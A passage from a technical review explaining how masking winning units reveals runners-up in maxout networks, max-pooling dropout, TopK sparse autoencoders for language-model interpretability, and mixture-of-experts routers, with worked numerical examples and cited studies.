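*Competitive Multi-scale Convolution* (Liao and Carneiro, 2015) describes a more extreme failure, in which one unit wins on every training input and the block becomes an ordinary linear unit. Liao and Carneiro gave the units in a block filters of different sizes to make this less likely. When one unit always wins, the block's other units are dead, and their latent responses may have little to do with the task.

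### Whether the network has run with a runner-up in charge

Later layers' responses to a knock-out are easier to interpret if those layers received similar signals during training. Goodfellow and colleagues applied dropout after taking the maximum, so their training never directly replaced the winner's value with the runner-up's.

Dropout could still change the winner indirectly during training by deleting some of the block's inputs. In the example, deleting the input when $x = 1.2$ sets $x$ to 0, and B wins with an output of 1.5. A knock-out instead leaves $x$ at 1.2, and B wins with an output of 2.1. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that such changes of winner may be relatively rare. They argue that dropout trains each block to give roughly the same output whichever inputs are missing.

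Springenberg and Riedmiller (2013), in *Improving Deep Neural Networks with Probabilistic Maxout Units*, let runners-up win more directly. They replaced the maximum with the kind of random draw Panousis and colleagues later used in local winner-take-all blocks, adding a setting for how heavily it favours the strongest unit. When they used random draws in an ordinary maxout network after training, its performance fell significantly. They concluded that the network was highly optimised for the largest responses and wasn't robust to the noise. Random draws can change the winners of many blocks at once, so this result doesn't show how much promoting a single runner-up would reduce performance. It does suggest that experimenters shouldn't expect a maxout network to process runners-up normally.

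Networks trained with the random draws performed about as well as maxout networks. On the ten-class photographs, their error was 11.35%, against 11.69% for maxout, which Springenberg and Riedmiller describe as a statistical tie. When they switched a smaller network of this kind to the plain maximum after training, its error rose to 14.13%, because the strongest unit now won every time, a condition the network had not trained under.

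The random draws also seem to have changed what the losers learned. In the first layer, units from the same block mostly looked like transformed versions of each other, whereas most units within a block of the ordinary maxout network looked unrelated. Springenberg and Riedmiller suggest that letting weaker units win makes the units of a block more similar. If so, knocking out the winner in such a network would reveal a runner-up that training had shaped into a substitute for it, and the runner-up's response would be weaker evidence of what units learn under ordinary competition.

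### Deleting candidates before max-pooling

Max-pooling is a similar competition in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. A pooling unit passes on the largest response from a small group of neighbouring positions. Srivastava (2018), in *New Architectures for Very Deep Learning*, points out that maxout compares independent units, while max-pooling compares one unit's responses at different positions. The losers in a pool therefore detect the same feature as the winner, and masking the winner shows whether that feature, or something resembling it, is also present nearby.

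Wu and Gu (2015) studied max-pooling dropout, which deletes candidates before the maximum is taken, in *Towards Dropout Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*. During training, each response in a pool is independently kept with probability $p$ or set to 0 with probability $q = 1 - p$. Setting a response to 0 is enough to remove it because ReLU responses are never negative.

Rank the responses from the strongest, with rank 1, to the weakest. The response of rank $r$ wins if dropout deletes all $r - 1$ stronger ones, which has probability $q^{r-1}$, and keeps the response itself, which has probability $p$. The deletions are independent, so

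$$P(\text{rank } r \text{ wins}) = p\,q^{\,r-1}$$

A pool of $n$ responses loses all of them with probability $q^n$, and it then outputs 0. Wu and Gu count ranks from the weakest response, so the exponent in their formula is $n - i$, but the probabilities are the same. The removal depth of a response is $r - 1$, so each additional rival that must be removed multiplies its chance of winning by $q$.

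Their example is a pool with the responses 1, 6, 5 and 3. The table gives each response's chance of winning with $p = 0.5$. It also gives the chances under stochastic pooling, an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus that picks each response with probability proportional to its size.

| Response | Rank | Max-pooling dropout | Stochastic pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
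| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.07 |
| None remains | – | 0.0625 | 0 |

Under max-pooling dropout, a unit's chance of winning depends on the rank of its response, not the size. The runner-up would still win a quarter of the time if the strongest response were 60 instead of 6.

After training, Wu and Gu stopped deleting responses and used the average output that the deletions would have produced. For this pool, the average is 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.0625 × 1, or about 4.69. They compared networks trained this way with networks that used ordinary max-pooling and no dropout:

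| Test error | Ordinary max-pooling, no dropout | Max-pooling dropout | Max-pooling dropout and dropout in the fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.81% | 0.47% | 0.39% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 16.50% | 13.85% | 11.29% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 44.47% | 40.15% | 37.13% |

Wu and Gu attribute the improvement to reduced overfitting. In smaller networks without dropout, the error on the training digits quickly fell to zero while the test error stayed at about 0.9%. The comparison shows that a network can learn to work well even when runners-up often replace winners, but it doesn't measure how much information the runners-up carry.

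### What this training changes for a later knock-out

During training, max-pooling dropout often passes the runner-up's response to the later layers. With $p = 0.5$, Wu and Gu's final digit network trained for 1,000 passes through the data. If the ranking in a pool stayed the same throughout, the runner-up would win about 250 times on each image. If masking the strongest response after training changes the network's answer, a lack of training on the runner-up's response is therefore a less likely explanation than in a maxout network.

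This advantage shrinks quickly as more rivals are removed. The networks for photographs used pools of nine responses, in which the weakest wins with probability $0.5^9$, or about twice in 1,000 passes. A response that the experimenter can reveal only by removing eight rivals has therefore rarely reached the later layers.

A knock-out can also produce a combination of pool outputs that was rare in training, even if each output was common on its own. During training with $p = 0.5$, dropout deletes the strongest response in about half of all pools at once, so it almost never removes one winner and leaves every other pool intact. Even the intact network can give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training. When Wu and Gu trained with a small $p$ and then used the plain maximum, the digit networks performed very poorly, presumably because the strongest response had seldom been the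 pool's output during training.

*MaxDropoutV2* (2022) describes a method that deliberately removes strong units. The original MaxDropout rescales a layer's values during training and sets every value above a threshold to 0. Later layers then learn to work without the strongest signals, but a losing unit takes the place of a removed one only if a competition follows the deletion.

An experimenter who uses Wu and Gu's averaging rule also has to interpret the size of the drop differently. If $S$ is the average output of the pool without its strongest response, the average for the full pool is $p\,z_{(1)} + q\,S$. Masking the strongest response therefore lowers the output by

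$$p\,(z_{(1)} - S)$$

For the responses 1, 6, 5 and 3, $S$ is about 3.38 and the drop is about 1.31, but the margin is 1. The drop equals the margin only if the experimenter uses the plain maximum, and these networks performed less well with that rule.

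## Sparse autoencoders that keep only the k strongest units

Researchers use the $k$-winners rule to study the internal workings of language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model carries a list of numbers that its layers read and add to. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this list has 768 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers learn little from reading the list directly. A sparse autoencoder represents the list with a few active units from a much larger set, called the dictionary, and then rebuilds the list from those units. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to one recognisable concept. They often call the units latents, a name unrelated to the latent response of a losing unit.

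### The encoder and the decoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took the $k$-winners rule from Makhzani and Frey's $k$-sparse autoencoders and applied it to GPT-2 small and GPT-4. For a list of activity $x$, the encoder computes the pre-activations and keeps the $k$ largest:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad y = \text{TopK}(z)$$

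The decoder rebuilds the activity from the outputs:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,y + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts the constant $b_{\text{pre}}$, which starts out as a typical list of activity, and the decoder adds it back. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is unit $j$'s direction, $d_j$. A winning unit adds its direction, multiplied by its output, to the rebuilt list, and a losing unit adds nothing. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

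Earlier sparse autoencoders used ReLUs and a penalty on the sum of the outputs. The penalty keeps most units at zero, but it also lowers the outputs of the units that should be active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this effect in a small synthetic model by keeping the same units active and searching for the outputs that would best reconstruct the activity. The outputs of the penalised autoencoder rose by 22.5% on average, while those of the TopK autoencoder hardly changed.

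Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 16 million units. Their code applies a ReLU after selecting the $k$ largest pre-activations. This makes almost no difference in ordinary runs, because those values are nearly always positive. But if a knock-out removes so many winners that units with negative pre-activations are selected, the ReLU sets those units' outputs to zero.

### Masking a winner and zeroing it

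A small example shows how a knock-out changes the rebuilt activity. Suppose the activity is $x = (4, 1)$ and the dictionary has three units, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Let $k = 1$ and $b_{\text{pre}} = 0$, and let each unit's encoder weights equal its direction. (Gao and colleagues start training with the weights and directions parallel, then let them diverge.) The pre-activations of A, B and C are then 4, 3.8 and 1.

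| Intervention | Active unit and its output | Rebuilt activity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, 4 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| A zeroed after the selection | none | (0, 0) | 17 |
| A masked before the selection | B, 3.8 | (3.04, 2.28) | 2.56 |
| A and B masked | C, 1 | (0, 1) | 16 |

If C is the unit under study, its removal depth is 2, and masking A alone produces a take-over by B.

In general, suppose the experimenter masks a set $M$ of $m$ winners. The next $m$ units in rank, the set $N$, take their places, and the rebuilt activity changes by

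$$\hat{x}' - \hat{x} = \sum_{i \in N} z_i d_i - \sum_{j \in M} z_j d_j$$

The other $k - m$ winners keep their outputs. Zeroing the same winners gives only the second sum.

Most researchers who ablate a feature in a sparse autoencoder set its output to zero. Bal's code, for example, encodes the activity, sets the chosen unit's output to 0 and decodes the result. Gao and colleagues ablated units one at a time and recorded how GPT-2's scores for possible next tokens changed, from the ablated token onwards. They summarised each ablation as the effective share of these scores that changed. The share was 10–14% for a unit of the autoencoder and about 60% for one of GPT-2's own 768 numbers. This method only works on winners, since zeroing a unit that already outputs zero has no effect.

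Zeroing and masking can give very different estimates of a winner's importance. In the example, zeroing A raises the error from 1 to 17, but masking A raises it only to 2.56 because B's direction is close to A's.

### Running with more units than in training

Masking is informative only if the losers' values carry information about the input. One can test this by raising the number of winners after training. Gao and colleagues changed $k$ to $k'$ in trained autoencoders and measured the error. The error kept falling for $k'$ slightly above $k$, as Makhzani and Frey had also found, but rose substantially for larger $k'$. Raising $k'$ had a milder effect on the predictions GPT-2 made from the rebuilt activity. Gao and colleagues interpret the result as a kind of overfitting to the $k$ used in training.

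In *scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers wrote that the value just below the cutoff is almost always still substantially positive. The rise therefore isn't due to units with negative values entering the code, and masking can usually reveal a positive pre-activation in a unit that narrowly misses a place.

Adding a losing unit can make the reconstruction worse even if the unit is selective, so a larger error doesn't show that the added units respond to the wrong things. In the example, running with $k' = 2$ adds B to A, and the squared error rises from 1 to 10.88; with $k' = 3$ it is 14.44. B's value of 3.8 correctly reflects how closely the activity matches B's direction, but A already accounts for most of that match, so the reconstruction includes it twice.

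Gao and colleagues also tested selectivity more directly, using 61 yes-or-no classification tasks such as recognising a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they searched for the single unit whose pre-activation best predicted the answer. TopK autoencoders generally did better than ReLU autoencoders, and both did much better than the model's own activations. Because pre-activations are computed before the selection, the scores combine texts on which a unit won with texts on which it lost. Most of the predictive power could therefore come from the wins.

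Evidence also suggests that some of the hidden values are noise. A program described each unit in GPT-2 autoencoders by the short token patterns that activate it. The share of activations these descriptions covered was over 1.5 times as large for TopK units as for ReLU units, with slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK units have fewer spurious activations, because the selection sets small values to zero. Masking many winners would let such values back in, so a unit promoted from far down the ranking needs a stricter check than one that narrowly lost.

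### Training signals that reach the losers

Under plain TopK training, a losing unit gets no error signal from inputs where it loses. Gao and colleagues made two additions that change this.

With Multi-TopK, training adds the error for a larger number of winners to the ordinary error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

The units ranked from $k + 1$ to $4k$ lose under the first term but win under the second, so training corrects them. After this training, increasing $k'$ no longer raised the error at any value the researchers chose. The autoencoder did slightly worse at $k$ itself, and in the online discussion the researcher recommended training a separate autoencoder for each $k$ instead.

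The result suggests that the steep rise under ordinary training comes from the missing correction and isn't inherent in low-ranked units. Multi-TopK partly helps with knock-outs. If the experimenter masks up to $3k$ winners or near-winners, the units that enter come from ranks that training has covered. But training measured the error only with all the winners present, so those units learned to add to the stronger ones, not to replace some of the winners as they do in a knock-out.

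The other addition is for units that never win. Gao and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it hadn't been active for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures up to 90% of the units ended up dead. To revive them, they gave the dead units a competition of their own. The main autoencoder leaves an error $e = x - \hat{x}$. The program ranks only the dead units, typically keeps the 512 with the largest pre-activations and rebuilds $e$ from them as $\hat{e}$. The full training objective is then

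$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. This auxiliary loss amounts to masking all the living units at every training step, and it adds only about 10% to the computing cost. The researchers also made each unit's starting encoder weights parallel to its direction. With both measures, only 7% of the units in the 16-million-unit autoencoder were dead.

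The auxiliary loss trains these dead units to reconstruct whatever the living units leave out, whereas dead units in a local winner-take-all block may still have their random starting weights. If masking later puts one of the trained units among the k strongest, its response may reflect that training, although it has never helped reconstruct a full activation vector.

### BatchTopK and fixed thresholds

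Some tokens probably need more units than others, and Gao and colleagues list the fixed number of active units as a weakness of their design. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) moved the limit from each input to the batch, the group of inputs a computer processes together in training. For a batch of $n$ inputs, the rule keeps the $nk$ largest values overall, so the number of active units can vary from input to input. These autoencoders consistently rebuilt the activity of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, better than TopK autoencoders did.

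The change also affects a knock-out, because units now compete across inputs. Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch has two inputs, with pre-activations of 9, 8, 7 and 1 on the first and 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 on the second.

| Rule | Values kept, nothing masked | Values kept, the 9 masked |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 9, 8 and 3, 2 | 8, 7 and 3, 2 |
| BatchTopK | 9, 8, 7 and 3 | 8, 7 and 3, 2 |

Under TopK, masking the unit with value 9 makes the unit with value 7 active on the same input. Under BatchTopK, the unit with value 7 was already active, so masking instead activates the unit with value 2 on the other input. An experimenter who looked only at the first input would see no new unit become active and might conclude that the masked unit had no close rivals.

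A fixed threshold removes the competition between units. A JumpReLU unit outputs its pre-activation if that exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and zero otherwise, regardless of the other units. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK autoencoder with $k = 64$ on the activity of GPT-4o. To classify texts with it, the researchers replaced TopK with one threshold for all units, set so that an average of 64 units were active per token. They did this because each unit's output under TopK depends on the other units, whereas a threshold lets a researcher compute each unit separately.

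Once a threshold replaces TopK, masking a winner does not activate a losing unit, so the experimenter has to lower the threshold to reveal one. Gao and colleagues found that a threshold matched TopK only when it left fewer units active on average than in training. When it left more units active than in training, its error was larger than TopK's, except in autoencoders trained with Multi-TopK.

### A single strong cue against a distributed signal

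The selection can also systematically disadvantage one kind of feature. Suppose the text contains step-by-step reasoning, and the activity combines a strong response to a recurring word such as "wait" with a weaker pattern, spread over thousands of directions, that reflects the reasoning itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) proved a result about how TopK treats such a mixture in a simplified model.

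In the model, the word contributes a value $a$ along one direction. The distributed signal has an expected energy (squared length) of $b^2$, spread at random over $n$ other directions, so each of its coordinates is normally distributed with variance $b^2/n$. The dictionary contains exactly these $n + 1$ directions, all at right angles, and the rule keeps the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values.

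The word's coordinate keeps its place whenever its absolute value is at least as large as the $k$-th largest value in the distributed signal. The chance that it loses satisfies

$$P(\text{cue loses}) \le 2n\,e^{-a^2 n / 2b^2}$$

The expected share of the distributed signal's energy that TopK keeps satisfies

$$\text{share kept} \le \frac{k}{n}\,\bigl(2\ln(2n) + 2\bigr)$$

The second bound holds because TopK keeps at most $k$ coordinates of the distributed signal. The kept energy is therefore at most $k$ times the largest squared coordinate, which grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

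With $n = 4{,}000$, $k = 32$, $b = 1$ and $a = 0.1$, the word has one hundredth of the energy of the distributed signal, yet it drops out of the top 32 fewer than two times in 100,000. TopK keeps at most 16% of the distributed signal on average. This bound is loose, and a direct calculation with the normal distribution gives about 7%.

In this model, the losing units all have accurate pre-activations, which together carry the reasoning signal. But masking the word's unit frees only one of the k places, and the unit that takes it carries about 0.2% of that signal, so the reconstruction still contains little of the reasoning. To recover the signal, an experimenter would have to read the pre-activations of many losing units together.

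Ma and colleagues offer the theory to motivate their experiments, not as a full account of how autoencoders train. Real dictionaries have overlapping directions, and the encoder of Gao and colleagues ranks signed values, so a unit with a large negative value loses. The experiments are still consistent with the theory. In 22 combinations of model, layer and data, Ma and colleagues selected the units that best distinguished reasoning texts from other texts. Between 45% and 90% of these units became active when they inserted a few associated tokens into texts without reasoning.

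### Outranked units and absorbed units

A unit can be inactive even when its concept is present, either because its pre-activation is high but other units' are higher, or because its encoder weights keep its pre-activation low. Masking those other units helps only in the first case.

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, one for "animal" and one for "dog". A text about a cat gives (2, 0), and a text about a dog gives (2, 4), since a dog is also an animal. The autoencoder has an animal unit and a dog unit, with $k = 1$. In one dictionary, the units are separate:

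- The animal unit has encoder weights (1, 0) and direction (1, 0).
- The dog unit has encoder weights (0, 1) and direction (0, 1).

In another, the dog unit has absorbed part of the animal unit's job:

- The animal unit has encoder weights (1, −0.5) and direction (1, 0).
- The dog unit has encoder weights (0, 1) and direction (0.5, 1).

| Text about a dog | Animal unit's pre-activation | Dog unit's pre-activation | Animal unit's output | Animal unit's output, dog unit masked | Squared error, nothing masked |
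|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Absorbed | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the cat text, the animal unit outputs 2 in both dictionaries and the error is 0. A researcher looking at its active examples would name it "animal" in both. On the dog text, it outputs 0 in both. Masking the dog unit makes the animal unit active in the dictionary with separate units, where it was only outranked. In the absorbed dictionary, the animal unit fills the empty place with a value of 0, so its output doesn't change. Reading its pre-activation doesn't reveal a response either. The unit would respond only if the experimenter changed the activity itself, for example by removing the "dog" part and leaving (2, 0).

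The errors in the table show why training favours absorption. When only one unit can stay active, the separate units can rebuild only (0, 4), while the absorbing dog unit rebuilds (2, 4) exactly. With a larger $k$, absorption still lets another unit stay active.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described feature absorption in the autoencoders of language models. According to Bal's summary, units that seemed to represent one concept did not respond to some inputs where the concept was plainly present, because more specific units responded instead. The sparsity requirement causes this whenever concepts form a hierarchy, and changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not fix it.

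Bal found that a unit's own weights can keep it inactive even without any hierarchy. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 units on a synthetic model that packs 22 features into eight numbers, then matched each feature to the unit with the closest direction. With $k = 4$, all 22 features had a nearly perfect match, but two of the matched units were never active when their feature was present. In both cases, the model had stored two features as exact opposites along one axis, and the autoencoder had learned one unit for the pair. The unit's pre-activation is positive for one feature and negative for the other, so the ReLU sets it to zero for the other even if it is among the $k$ strongest, and masking every rival would not activate it. Setting the unit's output to a negative number by hand still moved the right feature, so its direction was correct and only the encoder failed to use it.

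Bal also reports that with $k = 13$, where the autoencoder recovered the features less well, 17 of the 22 matched units were never active when their feature appeared alone. Bal attributes most of these cases to the unit losing the selection to stronger rivals. The evidence is indirect, because Bal's interventions zero or force a unit after the selection and never mask its rivals. In a later run with a new training procedure, only three of 18 well-matched units were silent, and all three belonged to pairs of opposites. A fourth unit was so close to the cutoff that a rounding difference made it silent on one operating system and active on another.

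### Units lost when adjectives are added

Evidence from language models suggests that many units become inactive for reasons other than being outranked. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) asked whether a sparse autoencoder represents a phrase by adding up the units for its parts. If it does, the units active on "shovel" should stay active on "yellow shovel", along with units for "yellow". Sufficiently wide autoencoders came close to this in a synthetic test, which gives the expectation some support.

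They built 200 series of sentences, each starting with a noun in "This is a ..." and adding up to five adjectives before it, one at a time. For each version, they recorded which units were active on the noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the units active on the plain noun were inactive once adjectives preceded it, and this share grew with the number of adjectives. They found broadly similar trends in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

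Bolik and colleagues designed the test for autoencoders without a fixed $k$, and they note that a TopK autoencoder cannot pass it. If 64 units are active on a token both before and after the change, and 16 of them are new, then exactly 16 old ones must have dropped out. Even if no old unit's pre-activation had changed, the loss rate would be 25%, and masking the 16 new units would bring back all the lost ones. Bolik and colleagues did not test BatchTopK autoencoders. These have no fixed limit per token, but a new unit on one token can still push out a unit on another.

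If units don't compete at the selection step, a unit can be lost only because its own pre-activation is low. Bolik and colleagues classed these pre-activations as near zero if they lay between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, meaning that the activity no longer matched the unit well. They classed those below $-\theta$ as negative, meaning that the activity pointed against the unit. For JumpReLU autoencoders, $\theta$ was the unit's threshold, and for the others it was 0.1.

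They applied this to lost units that had been active in an earlier layer. In Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, about 80% of these units had near-zero values on the noun, and few had negative values. The adjective had mostly removed the match between the activity and the unit, and had seldom made the activity oppose the unit. Masking other units would not restore the near-zero units or the negative ones.

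The researchers applied the same autoencoder to the activity of all the preceding layers to find out whether the information had existed earlier in the model. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost units had been active at some earlier point, usually on the noun itself, so the model had often represented the feature before the unit went silent. The check is approximate because they applied the autoencoder to layers it wasn't trained on.

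Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption, in which a unit for "yellow shovel" replaces one for "shovel", accounts for most of the loss. Matryoshka autoencoders, whose training aims to reduce absorption, showed the same general pattern as the other types. Bolik and colleagues also concluded that interference between overlapping directions probably could not explain the amount of loss on its own. The lost units scored slightly lower in an automatic test of how well a short description fits a unit, so some of them may never have had a simple meaning.

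### Matching pursuit

Masking a winner leaves its feature in the input, so any loser with a similar direction will still respond to it. In the small dictionary with A, B and C, masking A promoted B with an output of 3.8, of which 3.2 came from the part of the activity that A describes. To measure what a loser would add beyond the winner's part, an experimenter can use matching pursuit, which subtracts that part from the activity.

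Gao and colleagues trace sparse coding with large dictionaries to Mallat and Zhang (1993), who introduced matching pursuit for signals such as sound. An encoder based on it chooses one unit at a time. It starts with the residual $r = x$ and repeats three steps:

1. Compute each unit's value as $d_j \cdot r$, where $d_j$ has length 1.
2. Select the unit with the largest value and record that value as its output.
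3. Subtract the winner's contribution from $r$, and return to the first step until $k$ units have won.

If unit $a$ wins a round with the value $z_a$, the value of every other unit $j$ in the next round is

$$z_j' = z_j - z_a\,(d_j \cdot d_a)$$

The product $d_j \cdot d_a$ measures how much the two directions overlap. For $x = (4, 1)$, the values change as follows:

| Round | A | B | C | Winner |
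|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | C |

B falls from 3.8 to 0.6 because its overlap with A is 0.8. C has no overlap with A, so it keeps its value and wins the second round. Together, A and C rebuild (4, 1) exactly. With the same weights and $k = 2$, TopK selects A and B, which gives a squared error of 10.88. A trained TopK autoencoder can reduce such double counting by learning encoder weights that differ from the directions, but it still selects all its winners from a single ranking.

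Matching pursuit also computes each unit's value from its direction, so it has no separate encoder weights that could suppress a unit. In the dictionary where the dog unit has absorbed part of the animal unit's role, the dog unit wins the first round on the text about a dog. Its contribution accounts for the whole activity, (2, 4), so the animal unit's value falls from 2 to 0. If the experimenter masks the dog unit before the first round, the animal unit wins with a value of 2, a response that masking could not recover from the TopK encoder.

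In matching pursuit, a loser's value depends on which units won before it, so knocking out a winner changes the value the knock-out was meant to reveal. The same is true of networks whose units inhibit one another. In the small dictionary, C has a value of 1 in the second round if A won the first. With A masked, B wins the first round and leaves the residual (0.96, −1.28), so C's value in the second round is −1.28. Under TopK, C's pre-activation is 1 in both cases, and masking A changes only C's rank.

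## Mixture-of-experts routers with the top-ranked experts masked

Many large language models apply the $k$-winners rule to whole sub-networks, called experts. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. Mixtral has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and runs two per token, according to *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 has 256 in each of 58 layers and runs eight of them per token, plus one shared expert that runs on every token, according to *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025). If an experimenter masks the top-ranked experts, the router picks others instead.

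### One token and five experts

The router computes a score $\ell_i = w_i \cdot x$ for each expert $i$ from the token's activation vector $x$. Softmax, which also set the chances of winning in the blocks with random draws, turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$ proportional to $e^{\ell_i}$.

Suppose the router gives five experts, A to E, the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and the layer runs the two with the highest probabilities. Many models divide the probabilities of the chosen experts by their sum, here 0.7, and use the results to weight the experts' outputs. If the experimenter sets A's score to minus infinity before the selection, the layer runs B and C.

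| Expert | Probability | Weight | Probability, A masked | Weight, A masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| E | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Masking A doubles the other four probabilities but leaves their ratios unchanged. In both runs, the odds of B against C are $p_B / p_C = e^{\ell_B - \ell_C}$, or 4 to 3, because A's score cancels out. A researcher can therefore tell from an ordinary run which experts this layer would select if A were masked.

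Masking A also changes B's contribution, although B was already a winner. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, split the resulting change in the layer's output into two parts. If $f_i$ is expert $i$'s output for this token, the old output minus the new one is

$$(0.71 f_A - 0.43 f_C) + (0.29 - 0.57) f_B$$

The first part is the substitution error, and the second is the renormalisation error. Tseng and colleagues note that the renormalisation error is usually small, but here B's weight doubles because A was so dominant. In a $k$-winners layer of single units, the remaining winners keep their outputs.

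*Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) also tests a softer mask, which subtracts 2 or 5 from an expert's score. In the example, A's score is higher than C's by $\ln(0.5/0.15)$, or about 1.2, so A loses its place once the penalty exceeds that amount. With a penalty of 2, A drops to fourth.

### Why the router score is not enough

In a block of single units, a loser's pre-activation is also the value it would output if it won. A losing expert's score, however, determines only its rank and weight. Its output is a vector computed by a separate network with its own parameters, which the layer doesn't run when the expert loses. The experimenter therefore has to run C to learn what it would do with the token. Running C separately gives $f_C$, but measuring its effect on the model's prediction also requires running the later layers.

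The router's score is a poor guide to an expert's importance even among the winners. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) zeroed one winning expert at a time, without substituting another, in three models. They compared zeroing the winner with the highest router weight to zeroing the one with the lowest, at 200 tokens in each of five layers per model. The higher weight reliably predicted the larger effect only in the last layer of OLMoE. General statistics, such as how often an expert runs, did not reliably predict the effect in any tested layer.

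### Masking the top experts in DeepSeekMoE

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, used masking to test whether experts duplicate each other's knowledge. They proposed splitting experts into smaller ones and adding a shared expert for common knowledge, so that the other experts could specialise. Their test model had one shared expert and 63 others, from which the router chose seven per token. They compared it with a model of an older design, GShard, which had no shared expert and whose router chose two of 16 experts per token. Each GShard expert was six times as large as a DeepSeekMoE expert.

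Both models had a loss of 1.808 nats on the Pile, a large collection of texts. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so this loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 16%.

For each token, Dai and colleagues masked a share of the experts, starting with the most probable. The router then chose the usual number from the rest. As the masked share grew, DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more than GShard's. Dai and colleagues concluded that DeepSeekMoE's experts are less redundant, while GShard's remaining experts can partly make up for the missing ones. *Mixture of Tunable Experts* describes the damage as already significant when 1/16 of the experts are masked.

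At that share, GShard loses one of its two winners and DeepSeekMoE loses about four of its seven, a slightly larger fraction. At 1/8, GShard loses both, and DeepSeekMoE loses all seven and one runner-up. DeepSeekMoE keeps its shared expert throughout, which should reduce the damage.

The weighting is a possible confound. The equations of Dai and colleagues use the router's probabilities directly as weights, without dividing them by their sum over the chosen experts. Masking A after the softmax leaves B and C with weights of 0.2 and 0.15, so the total weight falls from 0.7 to 0.35. Masking A before the softmax gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.3, so the total stays at 0.7. The description of the experiment doesn't specify whether the mask came before or after the softmax. If it came after, some of the rise in loss could come from a weaker signal, however well the substitutes handle the token.

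Dai and colleagues ran two related tests. With only the top four of the seven experts running, the loss was close to that of an ordinary GShard model, 1.867, so the lower-ranked winners added fairly little. When they disabled the shared expert and ran one more of the others instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token from 16% to 9%. The extra expert could not replace the shared one, but the router had never had to choose experts without it.

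### Redundancy or unfamiliar tokens

Researchers often test whether an expert is redundant by removing it and measuring the loss. *How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) adds experts during early training and removes the newest one if disabling it doesn't raise the loss. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) rejects such tests as too coarse to detect fine-grained redundancy. Another problem is that the loss could rise because the substitute experts were never trained to handle the tokens that masking sends them.

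Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, show why this could happen. If $L$ is the loss on one token, $h$ the layer's output and $g_j$ expert $j$'s weight, training adjusts the expert's score according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_h L \cdot (f_j - h) & \text{if } j \text{ runs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training raises a selected expert's score if moving the layer's output towards that expert's output, $f_j$, would lower the loss. A losing expert's output isn't computed, so the prediction error on that token corrects neither its score nor its weights. Models usually have an additional training term that spreads tokens more evenly across experts. This can give rarely selected experts more training, but it doesn't indicate which experts would have predicted a particular token better.

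Unfamiliar tokens could also explain the steeper rise in DeepSeekMoE. Each of its experts processes 7/63, or 11%, of tokens on average, compared with 12.5% for each GShard expert, so they get a similar amount of training. But if DeepSeekMoE's experts are more specialised, each was trained on a narrower range of tokens. They would then overlap less in what they learned, and masking would send them less familiar tokens. The result is therefore better evidence that the experts are specialised than that they are irreplaceable, because the substitutes might learn to handle the new tokens after a short period of training, which Dai and colleagues did not try.

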